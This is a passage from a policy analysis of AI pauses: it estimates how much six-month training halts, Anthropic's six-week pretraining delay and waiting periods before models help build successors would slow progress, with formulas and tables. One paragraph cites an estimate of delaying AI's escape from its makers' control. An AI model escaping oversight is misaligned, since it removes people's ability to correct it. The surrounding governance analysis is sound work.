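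A regulator who wanted each wait to cover as much progress as six months did in 2023 would therefore have had to choose how to measure progress. The equivalent wait in 2026 is about 2.6 months on Epoch AI's index and 26 days on OpenAI's pretraining loss. A regulator who wanted more time to test bigger improvements would have had to lengthen the wait instead.

### What release dates leave out

A release date is the end of a process that outsiders mostly can't see. Let e(n) again be the end of training run n, and h(n) the time the lab then holds that model before release. The gap between two releases is

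[e(n+1) − e(n)] + [h(n+1) − h(n)]

so it matches the gap between the training runs only if the lab holds both models equally long. OpenAI held GPT-4 for more than six months. If it had held the next model for only one, the release gap would have been over five months shorter than the training gap. The chart by Cotra and colleagues also uses release dates, so if OpenAI began releasing its models sooner after training in 2026, part of the apparent acceleration could come from that.

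Labs can use a model internally before they sell it, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI's figures include an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. A METR graph includes unreleased Anthropic models, and dprkay (2026) infers in *dprkay's Shortform*, from matching dates, that two of them were built from the same pretrained models as public ones. These two differ from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the 29 points a year that METR's trend line shows.

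Companies also improve models without renaming them. Anthropic's October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the name but scored 4.3 points higher, more than the whole industry had been gaining in six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a new name but scored slightly below GPT-5. A rule based on names would have delayed GPT-5.1 but not the improved Sonnet.

Even a model's release date can be unclear. Epoch AI lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo under 25 January 2024, though OpenAI introduced it on 6 November. Keverenge reports that when early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI replied that some of them had used a version without its last-minute improvements. Changes in training take even longer to show up, so the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 for its next model will not affect release dates until 2027.

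## How much would a six-month halt in training slow AI progress?

A six-month halt that covered only large training runs, like the one proposed in 2023, would probably slow AI progress by much less than six months. Researchers would keep finding better methods and chip makers would keep delivering chips, so the first training run afterwards could make up for most of the delay. To slow progress by nearly six months, a halt would have to stop research too.

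### The length of a halt and the delay it causes

The delay caused by a halt is how much later a given level of capability arrives than it would have otherwise, so it depends on the level. Suppose a lab plans to start a four-month training run on 1 January and another, for a stronger model, on 1 July, and a halt covers the first half of the year. The lab skips the January run. By July it has the chips and methods for the stronger model, so it trains that one on schedule and finishes on 1 November. The stronger model's abilities arrive on time, but the abilities expected from the January model on 1 May arrive six months late.

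A run already under way loses only the time between reaching the threshold and the end of the halt. If Google had started a steady 100-day training run for Gemini Ultra on 1 July 2023, the run would have passed GPT-4's estimated compute on about 12 August. It would then have stopped for 41 days, until the pause ended, and finished on 19 November instead of 9 October. OpenAI had not started GPT-5, so the pause would have delayed that model very little.

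### What stops and what continues

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists the main activities that make a lab's AI more capable: experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with the other three. In the paper's illustrative example, these activities take 64% of a lab's compute, while serving customers takes 19%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked labs to stop only one of these activities, training, and only for systems more powerful than GPT-4.

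Such a halt would go roughly like this:

1. The lab stops its largest run, which frees thousands of chips.
2. It moves those chips to experiments, post-training, smaller models or customers.
3. Over the following months, researchers improve their methods and data, and the chips the lab ordered earlier arrive.
4. When the halt ends, the lab plans its next run around the chips, methods and data it has by then.

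A lab can't store the computing time it doesn't use during a halt, so its first training run afterwards is normally no larger than the one it could have started on that date without the halt. The run looks like a leap only because the lab skipped the model in between. The exception is a lab that uses the freed chips for extra experiments, finds better methods sooner and ends the halt slightly ahead of schedule in research.

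### A worked example

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Over six months it grows by

√12 ≈ 3.5

so the first run after the halt could have 3.5 times the effective compute of one started on its first day.

Those are round numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Ho and colleagues' estimate for efficiency is about sixfold. Together these give thirtyfold a year, or

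√30 ≈ 5.5

over six months.

How much of this growth survives the halt determines the delay. Let c and a be the yearly growth factors for compute and efficiency, H the length of the halt, x the share of compute growth that the lab loses during it, and y the share of efficiency growth. If growth afterwards returns to its usual rate, the lasting delay is

H × (x ln c + y ln a) / (ln c + ln a)

For a six-month halt, this gives:

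| During the halt | Delay at 4× and 3× a year | Delay at 5× and 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and research both grow as usual | 0 months | 0 months |
| Compute grows as usual, research at half speed | 1.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Compute stops growing, research continues as usual | 3.3 months | 2.8 months |
| Both stop | 6 months | 6 months |

The delay depends far more on which activities stop than on the exact growth rates. FLI exempted most research and did not ask anyone to stop buying chips, so its pause belongs near the top of the table. Models due during the six months would have come up to six months late, but later ones would have been delayed by zero to a couple of months.

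The calculation assumes that methods found in small experiments also work in large training runs, an assumption that matters to the debate over overhangs. It also assumes that AI does not speed up research, which has become much less realistic since 2023.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is the stock of chips and better methods that builds up during a halt and allows a larger jump in progress when the halt ends. According to a comment under the Planned Obsolescence post, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the pause proposed in the letter would create one. He reasoned that AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and that FLI wanted to stop the larger runs while allowing work on algorithms to continue. He considered sudden progress more dangerous than steady progress because it is harder to predict and cope with.

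Barnett thought that progress stays gradual because companies can't make their training runs a million times larger in a short time, but that they might be able to after a long ban. He also doubted that governments could lift a ban gradually. A global war might lead the United States to drop it overnight, and people afraid of a sudden jump would keep extending the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger.

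The argument is much stronger against an indefinite ban than against a six-month pause. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes about 8.6 years to grow a millionfold, and in six months it grows by a factor of 2.2. Even the 5.5-fold jump in effective compute is smaller than the eightfold difference in compute that FLI cited between GPT-4 and Google's Minerva. The pause could have made one step between models larger than usual, but it would not have caused the kind of leap Barnett feared unless governments had kept extending it.

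One reply is that the supply of chips limits how far labs can jump. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute has grown. If labs could expand their runs only at that rate, six months would multiply effective compute by √(2.5 × 6) ≈ 3.9 instead of 5.5. Labs can't easily compensate by training for longer, since runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, according to Epoch AI. Larger projects also take longer to prepare.

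That reply has limits, because the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, and a lab with enough money can take a larger share of it. Supply will constrain them more as their share grows. Chip sales were also surging in the year of the proposed pause, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so labs would have ended the pause with more new chips than today's growth rate suggests.

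Another reply is that a lab that can't train at scale may not discover which of its ideas work there. As Davidson pointed out, many better methods help mainly in large runs. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research, in which researchers try ideas in small experiments, run the best at full scale, and keep only part of the gain they saw in the small version.

If the reply is right, a halt slows research as well as training, so the overhang is smaller and the delay longer. But the reply gives little support to this pause. If the threshold was GPT-4's compute, labs could have kept testing their ideas in runs of up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the largest scale anyone had yet used. They would have missed only the lessons that require larger runs.

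The pause might even have sped up research on algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon. But the pause would have freed chips for experiments, so on the same assumption algorithms could have improved faster than usual for six months. The paper calls this assumption contestable.

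Larsen and colleagues point out that the overhang from a halt does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained beforehand, and that nobody has to use up the overhang if the limits last or are lifted gradually. They also note that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. They worry more about unused algorithms than unused chips, because rivals can steal algorithms or learn of them through leaks, whereas chips are hard to steal.

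### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a statement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the parameters that a thief would need to copy), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026).

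Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a much smaller figure for the effect on AI progress, a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. The figure comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. The group thinks it is slightly too low.

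A six-week delay matters a lot to a company's competitive position, since a rival can release its model first. It matters much less to when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic did not stop its research and could continue post-training its existing models.

Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. At the same proportion, a six-month halt would delay progress by about nine to 13 days. That is almost certainly too low for a halt starting now, because a lab can work around six weeks without a new pretrained model more easily than six months, and FLI's pause would also have stopped post-training that took a model past the threshold. Still, the estimate suggests that progress would continue during six months without large runs.

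Some people doubted that there had been a real delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretence. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, which doesn't specify what Anthropic's chips did in the meantime.

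A halt that barely delays AI capabilities may still achieve its stated purpose by giving people time for a specific job, provided they can finish it before training resumes. If a company's security team needs six weeks to protect a model's weights, a halt gives it that time before there are new weights to steal, however quickly research advances elsewhere in the company. FLI had a similar reason for wanting labs to write safety protocols before training anything stronger.

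### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

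Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the pause as an experiment and may lengthen it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". The rule does not stop the company from selling such a model or continuing to train it during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of AI hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping its makers' control, and progress stops completely during each wait, the waits would delay that escape by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

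Progress would not stop, though, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. If research runs at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, then n waits of w days each cause a delay of

n × w × (1 − v₁/v₂)

Häggström's figure of 84 days assumes that no research gets done with the old model during the six waits (v₁ = 0). If the old model allows research at 80% of the new one's speed, the waits delay research by only about 17 days.

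When models improve in many small steps, the sum comes to roughly

w × ln(V)

where V is the factor by which AI speeds up research between the start of the rule and the date in question. If AI does not speed up research, V is 1 and the rule delays nothing, which would have been nearly the case in 2023. If research becomes 2.7 times as fast, the delay is about one full wait, and if it becomes seven times as fast, about two.

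This is why a waiting period can slow progress more than a longer delay to pretraining. The delay to pretraining holds up one model once, while research continues with the best tools available. The waiting period applies to every new model, so researchers repeatedly go without the best tool, just when these tools are making the most difference. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

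They tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model separately from Lifland. The table shows their results beside his. All the results are model estimates, and the milestones are in order of difficulty.

| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
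| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays grow with each milestone, as the formula suggests, because research keeps speeding up. Gould and Bostock still consider them too short. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

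### How far to trust the estimates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the method behind these figures. The model starts from METR's time horizon and predicts when AI will take over a lab's coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will acquire research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments limits progress throughout. In most simulations, most of the progress comes from software, which is probably why delaying a pretraining run slows progress so little in this model.

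The group warns that it measured only some of the model's inputs and guessed the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 inputs. METR's alternative has eight, and in February it predicted that AI would not do more than 99% of AI research until late 2032.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the automation of coding was mid-2032. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect the next milestone, the automation of AI research, in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

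A single assumption can shift the forecast dates by more than any of the rules would. In ronbodkin's version of the model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if every part of research taste improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. If AI learns more slowly to judge whether an experiment's results will hold up in real use, that date moves to February 2029. The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because an error in the starting assumptions affects the forecasts both with and without the rule. But the delays still depend on how strongly AI speeds up research (V), which nobody can yet measure well.

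Lifland also assumed, in the waiting period's favour, that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. The wait would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Developers could continue training during the wait, because blocking training would create an overhang of unused algorithms and encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

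### The letter and the rules of 2026

FLI's pause differs from Anthropic's measures in nearly every respect:

| | FLI's letter | Anthropic's delay | Anthropic's wait | Amodei's proposed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date | The company's own judgement that security and alignment fell short | Each model that advances the frontier | Each model with significantly greater capabilities |
| Length | At least 6 months | At least 6 weeks | 14 days | 60–90 days at first |
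| What stops | Training above GPT-4's level | Pretraining of one model | Using the new model for capabilities research | Using the new model for capabilities research |
| Who is bound | All labs | Anthropic | Anthropic | All frontier AI companies, by law |
| Repeats? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 14-day wait is the shortest, but it would probably delay the automation of AI research more than the six-week delay to pretraining would. In 2023 the pretraining delay would have had the larger effect, because models then did little to speed up research and a halt to training would at least have kept the next model from being built.

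Delaying progress by six months or more would require a rule that also restricts research. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) is a temporary pause on all improvements to frontier models, including those used internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This pause would be close to the scenario in the bottom row of the first table, where compute and research both stop and a six-month halt delays progress by six months.

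A milder option than a halt is to cap the share of compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Companies would keep training, but with much less compute for experiments. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period before deployment, since the cap slows research at once and the waiting period has more effect later. A cap also creates an overhang, because a company can move all its chips back to research the day the cap ends.
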